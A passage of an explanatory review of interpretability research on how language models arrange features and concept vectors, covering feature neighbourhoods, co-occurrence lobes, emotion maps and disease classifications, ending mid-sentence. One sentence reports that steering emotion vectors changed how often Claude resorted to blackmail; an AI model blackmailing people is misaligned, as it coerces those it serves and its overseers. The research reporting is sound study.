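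The Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Anthropic also used in a well-known steering experiment, is active on mentions of the bridge in Japanese, Greek and Russian. It is also active on a picture of the bridge, although the researchers trained the dictionary only on text. This neighbourhood is therefore more than a list of words that appear near "Golden Gate Bridge" in English.

The neighbourhood of an immunology feature had a different shape, with several distinct clusters. One was about people with weakened immune systems. In one direction from it, the features were about specific diseases such as colds and flu, then immune responses, then the organs involved in them. In another direction, they were about microscopic parts of the immune system, such as antibodies, and then techniques such as vaccination. A cluster for immunity in legal and social contexts was well apart from all of these,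 though the width of the gap on a flat map means little. This cluster could be in the neighbourhood because of the shared word or the shared idea of protection, and cosines alone can't show which.

Templeton and colleagues found themes but no clean clusters around a feature for inner conflict. Features for balancing trade-offs were near features for opposing principles and legal conflict, while those for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt were in a different part of the neighbourhood. Anthropic's summary lists relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22" among the nearby concepts. These concepts share almost no vocabulary, which suggests that the model represents something that emotional conflict and logical contradiction have in common.

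Anthropic concluded that the arrangement of features matches human ideas of similarity "at least somewhat". It also speculated that this arrangement might be the source of Claude's skill with analogies, but the three neighbourhoods do not test this.

These examples were also hand-picked. Templeton and colleagues introduce them as "several features of interest", and the three dictionaries had more than 15 million alive features in total. The researchers report that close features consistently share a meaning or context, and they provide an interactive map for looking up others. But they don't report how often a randomly chosen feature has neighbours that make sense. For a random sample of features, written descriptions did predict well when each was active, but this tests features one at a time.

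People are also good at finding connections after the fact. Anyone who knows San Francisco can explain why a feature for *Vertigo* is near the one for the bridge, and could probably have explained one for fog or suspension cables too. It is harder to interpret a concept's absence from a neighbourhood, because the dictionaries were incomplete. Even the largest had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, and the smallest dictionary's "San Francisco" feature became eleven features in the largest. Near the bridge, all the features in a group about earthquakes came from the two larger dictionaries.

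### A test on a whole dictionary

Li and colleagues tested whether features that are active in the same documents also have similar directions, using a whole dictionary of features rather than chosen examples. The dictionary is public and has about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google.

They ran up to 1,024 tokens from each of 50,000 documents through the model and split these into blocks of 256 tokens. Two features co-occur if both are active somewhere in the same block, even on different tokens. This is coarser than the token-by-token co-activation that Suvorikova and colleagues define. For example, an "asthma" feature and an "inhaler" feature may never be active on the same token, but they could co-occur in most blocks about asthma.

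Li and colleagues tried five ways of turning these counts into a score. The one that agreed best with the geometry was the phi coefficient. Let $m_{11}$ be the number of blocks in which both features are active, $m_{00}$ the number in which neither is, and $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ the numbers in which only one of them is. Then

$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00} - m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}$$

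Suppose there are 1,000 blocks and two features are each active in 100 of them. If the features share 50 blocks, phi is (50 × 850 − 50 × 50)/90,000 = 0.44. If they share 10, the number expected by chance, phi is 0. Phi corrects for how common the features are, unlike plain co-activation. Two unrelated features that are each active in 900 blocks will share about 810, but their phi will still be about 0.

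The researchers then applied spectral clustering, which treats the features as a network where pairs with higher scores have stronger links. It divides the network into a chosen number of groups so that few strong links run between groups. The researchers called these groups "lobes", after the lobes of the brain. The clustering did not use the features' directions.

When the researchers divided the features into two lobes, one contained features active on code and mathematics, and the other contained features active on English prose. With three lobes, the prose lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat logs and parliamentary debates, and one mainly for scientific papers. To name the lobes, the researchers ran 10,000 documents through the model and recorded which lobe had the largest share of its features active in each block of text.

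The researchers compared the lobes with the geometry in two ways. First, they clustered the features again by the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the average for shuffled group labels. Second, they trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder vector and tested it on the fifth of the features they had held out. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the average for random directions.

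### How strong the agreement is

A result of 954 standard deviations rules out chance, but even a weak relation can reach almost any level of significance if the dictionary is large enough. The standard deviation here is the spread of the shuffled scores, which is tiny with 16,000 features. Shuffling produces a little accidental agreement, which averages out more completely as the number of features grows. For a fixed number of groups, the spread is roughly inversely proportional to the number of features. The same agreement would be about 95 standard deviations in a dictionary of 1,600 features, and about 10 in one of 160.

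The effect size is the agreement score itself, adjusted mutual information. Mutual information measures how much you learn about a feature's group in one clustering from its group in the other. The adjustment subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales the result, so that 0 means chance and 1 means identical groups. In Li and colleagues' chart of the 954-standard-deviation result, the labels on the score axis stop at 0.06, so the score can't be much higher than that. In their chart for other numbers of groups, the labels stop at 0.2.

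If two clusterings each divide the features into equal halves, a score of 0.06 means that about 64% of the features fall on matching sides, compared with 50% by chance. For a rough comparison, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) used the same score to compare clusters of a model's activations for everyday items with human categories. The scores ranged from near 0 to about 0.5 and tended to rise through the layers.

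The classifier did better. The labels on that chart suggest its accuracy was at most about 0.8, compared with 0.5 for guessing between two lobes. The two results are consistent because the classifier learned from examples which directions separate the lobes, whereas clustering by cosine had no examples and mostly grouped the features in other ways. So a feature's direction contains information about the kind of document it belongs to, but the document's subject explains only a small part of which features are close.

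Lobes are also far larger than neighbourhoods, so knowing that code features tend to be on one side of the space and prose features on the other doesn't show that "asthma" is near "bronchitis". In a smaller, more direct check in the same paper, Li and colleagues took each feature's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and computed phi for the pairs. Nearer neighbours had higher phi than randomly chosen pairs, and the difference was larger in layer 12 than in layer 0. The co-occurrence theory would predict this, although they say they haven't explained why the structure forms.

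### The search for parallelograms

If the arithmetic of word vectors carries over to features, sets of four such as "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" should form parallelograms. Li and colleagues looked for these shapes by clustering the differences between pairs of features. Each cluster should correspond to one relation, such as male to female or country to capital, but they found mostly noise.

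To find out why, the researchers examined the model's activations for pairs of words whose relation they already knew. The differences between the two words' activations did not line up across pairs either. The largest source of variation among these differences was word length, which has nothing to do with the relation.

A toy example with two numbers per word shows how word length can obscure a relation that pairs of words share. Suppose the step from country to capital always adds 3 to the first number, and the second number is the length of the word in letters. The step from Austria to Vienna is then (3, −1), because Vienna is one letter shorter. The step from Switzerland to Bern is (3, −7). The cosine between these steps is 0.66, but it is 1 if you ignore the second number.

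Li and colleagues removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that best separate labelled groups relative to the spread within each group. The clusters tightened, and quadruples such as Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern came much closer to the expected shape.

This success is limited. The method requires labels showing which pairs belong to which relation. It also optimises its directions to make the labelled groups compact, which guarantees some tightening. And the improvement appeared in the model's activations for known words, whereas the original search was among unlabelled features. The published conclusion, that parallelograms "may be revealed" after the projection, is suitably cautious.

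Distractions such as word length also matter for ordinary neighbourhoods. If they can dominate the difference between two activations, they can also influence which directions are close together.

Li and colleagues found more structure when they measured the overall shape of the dictionary. The spread of the decoder vectors fell steadily from the widest axis to the narrower ones, whereas random directions would spread almost equally along every axis. The drop was steepest in the middle layers. By their fit, the variance along the hundredth axis in layer 12 is about 11% of that along the first, compared with about a third in layers 0 and 24. The features were also most strongly clustered in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that these layers may compress information into fewer directions, but the pattern was much weaker in the model's raw activations than in the dictionary, so some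 of it may come from the autoencoder.

### Groups based only on activity

Some maps ignore direction. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) recorded whether each feature was active on each sample of text, scored every pair of features by how much one's activity reveals about the other's, and linked the top 1% of pairs in a network. A community-detection algorithm then divided the features into groups, and the paper kept the 814 groups with at least four members.

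Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped features by the tasks that activate them. They collected test datasets for a wide range of abilities, ran them through Gemma-2-2b, and clustered features with similar patterns of activity across the tasks. They tried between 10 and 300 groups and chose 270, which had the best combined score for clustering quality, description quality and lack of overlap. They call the groups parcels, a term from brain mapping. One parcel, named "Contradiction Analysis", covers whether one statement contradicts another.

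To check that the parcels were coherent, Sun and colleagues compared the texts that activate them most strongly. The average similarity was 0.638 within a parcel and 0.433 between parcels. The test statistic they report is the largest possible for 270 parcels, so similarity was higher within than between for every parcel. But part of this gap follows from the method, because features that respond to the same tasks tend to have similar top texts, however the model uses those features.

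Other checks are less circular. Descriptions of the parcels were better than descriptions of random groups at predicting how strongly held-out examples would activate the features described. Suppressing the parcels most closely linked to an ability lowered the probability of the correct answer more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. The researchers also matched parcels across Gemma-2-2b, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and a larger Gemma model. Matched parcels resembled each other more than random ones did, but the researchers describe the organisation as only partly shared.

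These results support the idea that groups of features are useful units for describing a model. They provide no evidence about whether features with similar directions belong together, because the groups were formed without using direction.

### Neighbours by direction and by description

Concept Explorer, Marcílio-Jr and Eler's map of SmolLM2, also leaves out direction, but does so by placing features according to their written descriptions. To give a coarse overview, the program takes random walks through a network of similar descriptions and picks the features it visits most often as landmarks. A user can then zoom in on the features around a landmark. A landmark with few features around it, or one far from any dense group, may represent a rare concept.

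In one example, a single landmark represented 20 features for markers and symbols. Zooming in separated these into programming tokens, list separators and placeholder marks such as double angle brackets. The prompt that asked GPT-5 mini to describe each feature marked the token that activated it with double angle brackets, and several descriptions treat the brackets as part of the text. One describes command words highlighted with "double-angle-bracket markup". Because the map is built from these descriptions, at least part of this neighbourhood probably comes from the prompt and not from SmolLM2. Marcílio-Jr and Eler present the map as a demonstration and don't test it statistically.

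A map of descriptions and a map of directions can disagree sharply about the same features. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, found this while studying how much of the preceding text a feature depends on. They took the 32 passages that activated a feature most strongly and worked out how much a small change to each of the preceding tokens would change the feature's strength. They squared these effects and scaled them to shares $p_t$ that add up to 1. The feature's score, averaged over the passages, is the entropy

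$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

The score is 0 bits if a single token has all the influence, and 3 bits if eight tokens share it equally. The study used 128 tokens, so the maximum is 7 bits. A feature that detects one word should score low, and one that depends on the general meaning of a whole passage should score high.

Lin and colleagues chose six features of Gemma-2-2b to cover the range of scores, all from the layer that Li and colleagues had tested. For each, they listed the nearest features by decoder cosine and the nearest by similarity of description. The table gives the top three for three of the six features, with scores in bits.

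| Chosen feature | Nearest by direction | Nearest by description |
|---|---|---|
| People named Robert (0.98) | Smoking and health (1.81); the name "Robert" (1.00); the word "once" (1.50) | The name "Robert" (1.00); specific people or names (4.76); specific people or names (3.62) |
| Quality, reliability or suitability (1.50) | Approval (1.55); improvement or optimisation (1.40); "best" or "optimal" (1.53) | Quality control and standards (3.93); suitability (4.07); choosing suitable products (4.52) |
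| Conditional language and uncertainty (5.09) | Medical procedures and their effectiveness (5.30); inclusive language (5.41); disappointment and frustration (3.58) | Conditional statements (3.20); conditional statements (3.36); possibility (1.44) |

The neighbours by description all share a topic, but their scores vary widely. The neighbours by direction have scores much closer to the chosen feature's, and their topics are mixed. "Best" is a sensible neighbour for "quality", but smoking and "once" have no obvious connection with Robert.

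Lin and colleagues explain that features on the same topic may need different amounts of context. One feature might be active on the word "beauty", and another on a passage that describes a beautiful scene without using the word. The two features would be described in almost the same way, but the model has to compute them in quite different ways.

This finding bears on a disagreement over what decoder cosine measures. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that it directly measures semantic redundancy, the duplication of content between two features. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) treats it only as a sign that two features write in similar directions. The lists around "Robert" and "uncertainty" favour this narrower reading for ordinary neighbours, though two features that are almost parallel might still be redundant.

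Six features are too few to show how common mismatched neighbours are. A language model wrote the descriptions from a sample of passages, so they may also be wrong, and the "smoking" feature may have more to do with Robert than its description suggests. Still, the result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that the subject of the text explained only a little of the geometry in the same layer of the same model.

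This result is harder to reconcile with the orderly neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet. The choice of examples, the models and the size of the dictionaries may each explain some of the difference. In a dictionary of 16,000 features, "Robert" may have only one close relative, so the rest of its list of nearest neighbours is filled with the next closest features, even if they are far away. With 15 million features, there are many more candidates, so a list of ten can consist entirely of close relatives. To separate these explanations, researchers could draw features at random from small and large dictionaries for one model, and ask people who can't see the distances to judge which of each feature's nearest neighbours are related to it.

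## Maps of emotion concepts

Maps of emotion concepts are easier to judge than lists of neighbours from an unlabelled dictionary, where nobody has an independent measure of how close "Robert" should be to "smoking". Psychologists have spent decades asking people to rate emotion words, so researchers can compare a model's map with a human one.

Most of these ratings use two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how agitated or calm it is. In 1980 the psychologist James Russell proposed the circumplex model, in which emotions lie around a circle with valence and arousal as its axes. Excitement is pleasant and agitated, anger is unpleasant and agitated, sadness is unpleasant and subdued, and relief is pleasant and subdued.

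Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed map of this kind in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, computing a concept vector for each of 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### From stories to emotion vectors

The researchers needed text that clearly conveyed each emotion without naming it. They had Claude write 12 one-paragraph stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight that makes a traveller miss an important event. This produced 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in all. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, and to convey the feeling through what the character did, said, thought and physically felt.

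They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream at every layer. In each story they averaged the activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Let $\bar h_e$ be the average over all the stories for emotion $e$. Subtracting the average over all 171 emotions gives

$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}$$

The subtraction cancels what all the stories share, but some unrelated properties still affected the vectors, so the researchers added a second step. They had a model write dialogues with no emotional content at all, not even pleasantries, and found the principal components $u_1, u_2, \dots$ that explain half the variance of the activations on this neutral text. They then removed these components from each emotion vector:

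$$\hat v_e = v_e - \sum_k (u_k \cdot v_e)\, u_k$$

The idea is that a direction is unlikely to be specific to emotion if emotionless text varies a lot along it. The main findings also hold without this step.

Because the baseline is the average emotion, each vector describes how one emotion differs from the rest of the list. If the list had only three emotions, with average activations of (6, 2, 5) for joy, (2, 1, 5) for sadness and (1, 3, 5) for fear, the overall average would be (3, 2, 5) and the vectors would be (3, 0, 0), (−1, −1, 0) and (−2, 1, 0). Sadness and fear would have a cosine of 0.32, and both would point away from joy. Without joy, the average would be (1.5, 2, 5), and the vectors for sadness and fear would become (0.5, −1, 0) and (−0.5, 1, 0). Their cosine would be −1, making them opposites even though the model had not changed. With 171 emotions, adding or removing one makes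 little difference, but a negative cosine still means only that two emotions differ from the list's average in opposite ways.

### Ten clusters and two main axes

On the map, fear is close to anxiety, joy to excitement and sadness to grief, while the vectors for joy and sadness have a negative cosine similarity. The researchers used k-means to sort the vectors into ten clusters, but they chose that number themselves, so it isn't a finding. One cluster contains joy, excitement and elation, another sadness, grief and melancholy, and a third anger, hostility and frustration. The list of emotions also includes many near-synonyms, such as afraid, frightened, scared and terrified, that almost any method would group together.

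PCA is a better test, because nothing in the calculation refers to pleasantness or intensity. The first component, with 26% of the variance, runs from fear and panic at one end to joy and optimism at the other. For the 45 words that also appear in a study of human ratings, its correlation with valence is 0.81. The second component, with 15% of the variance, separates serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones, and has a correlation of 0.66 with arousal. (In some layers arousal is spread over the second and third components.)

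Squaring each correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, about 66% for valence and 44% for arousal. The two components together account for 41% of the variance among the vectors, so most of the differences among the 171 emotions lie outside this plane. Anger and fear, for example, are both unpleasant and agitated, so valence and arousal alone barely distinguish them.

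The map also changes little from the early-middle layers to the late ones. Directions in different layers aren't directly comparable, so the researchers computed the cosine between every pair of emotions in each of 14 layers and compared the resulting tables. Most of the other results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

### Would word vectors give the same map?

Sofroniew and colleagues treat this map as a sanity check on their vectors and don't find its geometry surprising. They expect that a simple embedding model might show similar structure if given the same stories, or even just the emotion words. Stories about different emotions can share details. In the published samples, a nervous player outside a coach's office and a desperate man in a pawn shop both keep wiping sweaty palms on their jeans, so a program that only counted words would place these two emotions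 close together.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested the idea with word vectors. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 from an independent replication, in which a Qwen model followed the same prompt for 12 emotions. He represented each story as the plain average of its words' vectors, ignoring word order. The vectors came from GloVe or one of two similar sets. Barenholtz then built emotion vectors from these averages using Anthropic's method and tested them on stories about new topics.

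The score was AUC, the chance that a story about the right emotion gets a higher reading than a story about another one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the word vectors reached 0.84 to 0.88. Even the vector for the emotion's name, used without any stories, achieved a substantial part of this performance. So keeping the name of an emotion out of the stories doesn't rule out an explanation based on vocabulary. This experiment tests emotion recognition rather than the layout of the map, but Barenholtz also cites work from 2017 that recovered human ratings of valence and arousal from word vectors.

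In Claude's late layers, emotion vectors reflect how context changes the meaning of words. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, and only the dose varies. The "terrified" vector showed no clear difference between 1,000 mg and 8,000 mg in early layers, but in late layers it was more active for the dangerous 8,000 mg dose. Similarly, "feeling" an emotion and "not feeling" it produced similar readings at the emotion word in early layers, but by the late layers the reading for the negated version was close to zero.

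Changing 1,000 to 8,000 shifts an average of fixed word vectors by the same amount whether the sentence is about milligrams of Tylenol or metres of rope, so the average can't reflect the difference between the two cases. Word vectors could have produced much the same map, so the evidence that Claude does more than associate words comes from its readings on particular sentences.

### Whose emotion the vectors follow

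A high reading on the "afraid" vector might reflect the emotion of the user, Claude or somebody in a story. To separate the first two, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts for which a sensible reply would differ in emotional tone from the user's message. In one, a user has put an entire retirement fund into a cryptocurrency on a coworker's recommendation. They took readings at the end of the user's message and again at the colon just before Claude's reply. Readings at the colon correlated more strongly with those during the reply (0.87) than readings at the end of the message did (0.59). Within a few tokens, the readings had shifted from the user's emotion to the tone of the coming reply.

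The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. When Claude writes a story, for example, they temporarily represent the character's emotions and may return to representing Claude's own at the end, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers.

The researchers also looked for a vector that represents a character's lasting emotional state. They generated dialogues in which a character hid an emotion or talked about something unrelated to it, and trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions the character felt. On new dialogues, the probe was right 39% of the time when the topic was neutral and 83% when the character was discussing other people, compared with 6.7% for random guessing. But on ordinary documents, its strongest readings came from passages with little discernible emotion,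 which suggests that it had learned quirks of the dialogues. A lasting state might still exist in a form that a linear probe can't find. Claude might also work without one, because attention lets it use earlier tokens to recover an emotion when it becomes relevant.

Another experiment showed that Claude has at least two maps of the emotions. The researchers generated conversations between a human and an AI assistant and assigned each speaker an emotion independently. From the same tokens, they computed one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever was speaking and another for the emotion of the other party. For a given emotion, the two vectors were nearly at right angles, so if you compared the two "afraid" vectors directly, they would seem unrelated. But the cosines between emotions were almost the same within each set, so both sets have the same neighbourhoods.

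Neither map is specific to Claude's persona. When the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", they got nearly the same vectors. They think the model acquired these representations in pretraining, when it learned to predict text written by people, and that later training mostly changed when each one is active.

### The same map in other models

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) applies Anthropic's method to two small open models, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Anthropic did not release its code, so the researchers reconstructed the method from the written description. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and the researchers ran both sets of stories through both models. In all four combinations, the first principal component matched human valence ratings, with peak correlations from 0.72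 to 0.83. Each peak is the best result from 31 layers in one model or 40 in the other, whereas Anthropic's figure comes from the layer it used for most of its analyses, so the comparison slightly favours the open models.

Valence appeared at different depths in the two models. In Apertus, its correlation with the first component stayed near zero for the first half of the layers and then rose sharply. In Gemma, the correlation peaked before the middle and, with the Apertus stories, fell back to near zero by layer 18 of 42. Yet the overall arrangement of Gemma's emotion vectors stayed similar across layers, according to a measure that ignores rotation. Valence had most likely moved to a lower component, where a search limited to the first would miss it.

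Arousal replicated poorly. Its correlation with the second component never exceeded 0.21 in either model with the Apertus stories, but peaked at 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma with the Gemma stories. How well a map captures arousal therefore depends partly on the text researchers use to make it. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity, but they haven't checked.

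Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already compared English and Chinese in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*. For each of 26 emotions, they took up to ten closely associated words in each language and collected every sparse autoencoder feature that was active on those words in a Gemma model and a Llama model. The features found in both languages predicted human ratings of more than 11,000 words in each language about as well as the autoencoder's full set of features did. Features found in neither language predicted the ratings less well. Predictors trained on words in one language also worked on words in the other, though less accurately than within the same language. Arousal was again harder to predict than valence.

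This suggests that English and Chinese emotion words draw on many of the same features, but the sets are very broad. The English set contains 8,249 of the roughly 16,000 features in the Gemma dictionary, or about half. Many of these probably have little to do with emotion in particular.

### A circle or a V

Emotions can match valence and arousal ratings well without forming Russell's circle, because points that fill a disc or lie along a V could match the ratings just as well. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) do report a circle in Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. They computed a concept vector for each of the 27 emotions in GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people have labelled by emotion or as neutral, and used the neutral comments as the baseline. They then asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, and used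 regression to find the combination of principal components that best reproduced the ratings.

In Llama, positions along the fitted axes correlated at 0.97 with the model's valence ratings and 0.87 with its arousal ratings, and the emotions lay roughly in a ring. But points that reproduce the ratings this closely will form much the same shape, so the ring could largely reflect how the model rates 27 words. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method aligns the axes with the ratings by construction, but point out that it doesn't strictly guarantee a circle.

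The ring is also loose. The circularity score, which is the average distance from the centre divided by the standard deviation of those distances, was 4.08 for Llama, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B. Points scattered evenly over a disc would score about 2.8, so the evidence for a ring is reasonable in Llama and weak in Qwen3-14B.

The axes were also tested on 44,728 English words with human ratings, most of which were not used to fit them. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. The arousal figure may be low partly because a word on its own gives little idea of how intense a situation is.

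The models' ratings are a second kind of map, which researchers can make without looking inside the model. The two kinds agree fairly well here. When the researchers fitted the axes to human ratings instead of the model's own, the new valence axis had a cosine above 0.90 with the old one in every layer, and the new arousal axis had one above 0.65. A map made from answers takes less work to make and doesn't require access to the model's activations. But it can't show which directions or layers the model uses, and a model could give human-like ratings just because its training text describes emotions in those terms.

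Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used the same Reddit comments without fitting any axes to ratings. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in each comment and kept the activations for the comments that the models got right. For every pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell their activations apart and treated its accuracy as the distance between the emotions. When they laid out the emotions on a page according to these distances, they got a V, with neutral at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other.

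Emotion concepts in Gemma and Mistral form a V, a shape psychologists have also increasingly adopted because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be intense. The layout matched human ratings significantly better than shuffled labels did in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. The concepts also formed a V in the much larger Llama-3-70B.

A V shape is bent, so it doesn't fit the simplest linear picture. To measure the bend, Choi and Weber replaced straight-line distances with distances along a chain of close neighbours, so the route from joy to grief might pass through neutral. This preserved the neighbourhoods better when they reduced the emotions to one dimension, but made almost no difference with two or more. They conclude that the curvature is modest and that straight directions remain a good approximation.

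The variation was also spread over many dimensions. By one measure, the 20 emotions in Gemma occupied about 17 of a possible 19 dimensions. Part of this may come from using accuracy as a distance. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and the average in Gemma was above 90%, so most pairs of emotions were almost as far apart as the measure allows.

### Pain, fear and the choice of baseline

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found that the directions for pain and fear are almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.12 across 25 open models. A map based on valence and arousal should put the two close together, because both are unpleasant and intense. The team had first looked for pain among labelled sparse autoencoder features in three models, but found no feature that captured it cleanly.

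They therefore computed a concept vector from 200 sentences, each followed by the words "I feel:". The sentences fall into ten categories. Five describe pain in a broad sense that includes grief, humiliation and repeated failure. The other five are controls: fear, other negative emotions (mainly anger and disgust), bad events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral statements. For the pain direction, they used all five controls together as the baseline, then removed the main components of the control sentences, much as Anthropic did with its neutral dialogues. For the fear direction, they used only the neutral sentences as the baseline.

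Fear is therefore part of the baseline for pain, and subtracting that baseline removes much of what pain and fear share. When Tagliabue and colleagues measured every direction from the same neutral baseline, pain's cosine rose to 0.58 with fear and 0.77 with negative emotion, making it a close neighbour of both. The cosine between fear and negative emotion was 0.66.

Both maps are correct. The neutral baseline shows how pain in general relates to fear, while the mixed one isolates whatever is specific to pain. That specific part seems to be real, because the researchers built one pain direction from rigid templates and another from freely worded sentences, and the two had a cosine of 0.61 even with the mixed baseline.

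The choice of baseline probably also explains why pain appears closer to joy than to anger in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026). The paper reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the pain direction has a cosine of 0.24 with joy, 0.16 with anger and 0.00 with calm. The controls for pain included anger but had no category for joy, so subtracting them would have removed much of what pain shares with anger and left anything it shares with joy, such as intensity.

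Tagliabue and colleagues found that word vectors can also separate the pain sentences from the controls, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, and Barenholtz got nearly the same result. But word vectors don't reproduce some other properties of the pain direction. With word vectors, the two versions of the direction had a cosine of only 0.14 to 0.30.

Tagliabue and colleagues found a second difference when they compared conversations in which a user mistreats the model, for example by insulting it or repeatedly rejecting its work, with conversations in which a user describes their own suffering. In the language models, the pain direction was about one standard deviation more active for mistreatment than for the user's suffering. With word vectors, the gap ranged from −0.44 to 0.30, because both kinds of conversation use similar words. The fear and negative-emotion directions were more active for the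 user's suffering. Threats to shut the model down scored 0.70 on fear and 0.23 on pain.

The researchers took the readings just as the model was about to reply, and they note that the direction might represent the pain of whoever is speaking rather than the model's own pain in particular. Anthropic found separate vectors for the present speaker and the other speaker, which makes this a serious possibility.

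### An objection from affective science

Anthropic describes Claude as having "functional emotions", which Sofroniew and colleagues define as patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person under the influence of an emotion and that depend on the emotion vectors. As evidence of this dependence, steering with the vectors changed Claude's preferences and how often it resorted to blackmail. The researchers do not claim that Claude feels anything or that emotions have a special status inside the model, and they expect that similar methods would find vectors for hunger or fatigue.

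In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that even the term "functional emotions" is too strong. They object on grounds of function, not because Claude lacks a body, and they set consciousness aside. In their account, emotions serve to interpret a situation and to reorganise how the mind works in response. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and they count these changes as part of the emotion itself.

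They give Claude partial credit for the first job because its vectors respond to the meaning of a situation. But they see one consistent vector per emotion as a reason for doubt. Brain imaging has not found a consistent signature for each human emotion, and a meta-analysis of hundreds of studies found no brain region specific to one. They think people assemble an emotion anew each time, so to them a fixed "fear" vector looks more like knowledge of what fear means than like a state of fear.

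The consistency part of this argument is weaker than it looks. Each emotion vector is an average over 1,200 stories, so the method produces one vector per emotion however much the stories differ. To find out whether fear has a uniform signature in Claude, researchers would have to measure how much the activations vary across frightened characters.

The distinction between a concept and a state is harder to dismiss, and Sofroniew and colleagues largely accept it. They interpret their results as evidence that models represent emotion concepts and that these representations influence behaviour. They found no lasting emotional state, but they doubt that persistence is a fair test for a transformer, which can look up earlier text. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also distinguishes functional emotion from emotional character, meaning a stable and integrated set of emotional dispositions.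 Vectors that apply equally to Claude, the user and a fictional detective aren't evidence of such a character.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether Claude's emotion vectors reorganise its processing. Goldenberg and Gross say they don't, because the structure of the computation is the same for every token and the vectors merely influence the output as any other context would. The structure is fixed, but which earlier tokens an attention head reads depends on the current activations, so an active "afraid" vector could in principle direct more attention to threatening words. Anthropic's experiments mostly measured what Claude wrote and chose, so they leave open whether this happens.

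Goldenberg and Gross say they would change their minds if they saw sustained changes in attention, processing speed, and the kinds of response the model gives. Speed has no obvious counterpart within a single token, which always takes the same number of layers, though a model might reason for fewer tokens before it acts. Attention is easier to test. Researchers could add the "afraid" vector while a model reads a long document, then check whether its attention heads concentrate on the dangers it describes and continue to do so after the steering stops.

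## Maps of diseases

Diseases allow a stricter check than emotion words, whose ratings record people's impressions. Medicine has an official classification, the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which experts built for reasons unrelated to AI. After almost every hospital stay, a trained coder reads the notes and assigns ICD codes. Researchers therefore have a hierarchy of diseases and many texts that experts have already labelled.

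### The ICD as a yardstick

Thukral, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe the levels of ICD-10-CM, the American version of the ICD's tenth revision, in *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models*. For example, the code S72.001A is for a broken hip. Its first three characters, S72, are the category "fracture of femur". This category belongs to the block S70–S79, for injuries to the hip and thigh, which is part of a chapter on injuries and poisoning. The characters after the point can give the cause, exact site, severity and type of visit.

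Two diseases are close in the hierarchy if they share a low-level group. Asthma and chronic bronchitis are in the same block, while asthma and heart attack are in different chapters.

Many diseases could fit in several parts of the ICD, though, and each is filed in only one. Kidney damage from type 2 diabetes is under diabetes, away from most other kidney diseases. Gout, in which a build-up of uric acid inflames the joints, was classed as a metabolic disorder in the ninth revision but moved to the musculoskeletal chapter in the tenth. A model that places gout next to arthritis would therefore fail a test based on the ninth revision and pass one based on the tenth. *xMICD* (2026) also points out that similarity learned from data may reflect which diagnoses occur together, which the hierarchy doesn't record. So a model that disagrees with the ICD isn't necessarily wrong, although agreement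 is still informative.

### Disease chapters in language models

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, looked for the 17 disease chapters of ICD-9 in 11 open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The 8,617 discharge notes they used came from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital. They labelled each note only with the chapter of its primary code, because coders sometimes copy secondary codes from earlier visits or add them for billing. They used half of the notes to choose features and build directions and the other half to test them, with no patient in both halves.

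For each note, they averaged the activations over all the tokens and passed the average through a sparse autoencoder. If $\bar z_C$ lists the average strength of every feature on notes from chapter $C$, and $\bar z_{\neg C}$ does the same for all other notes, the direction for the chapter is

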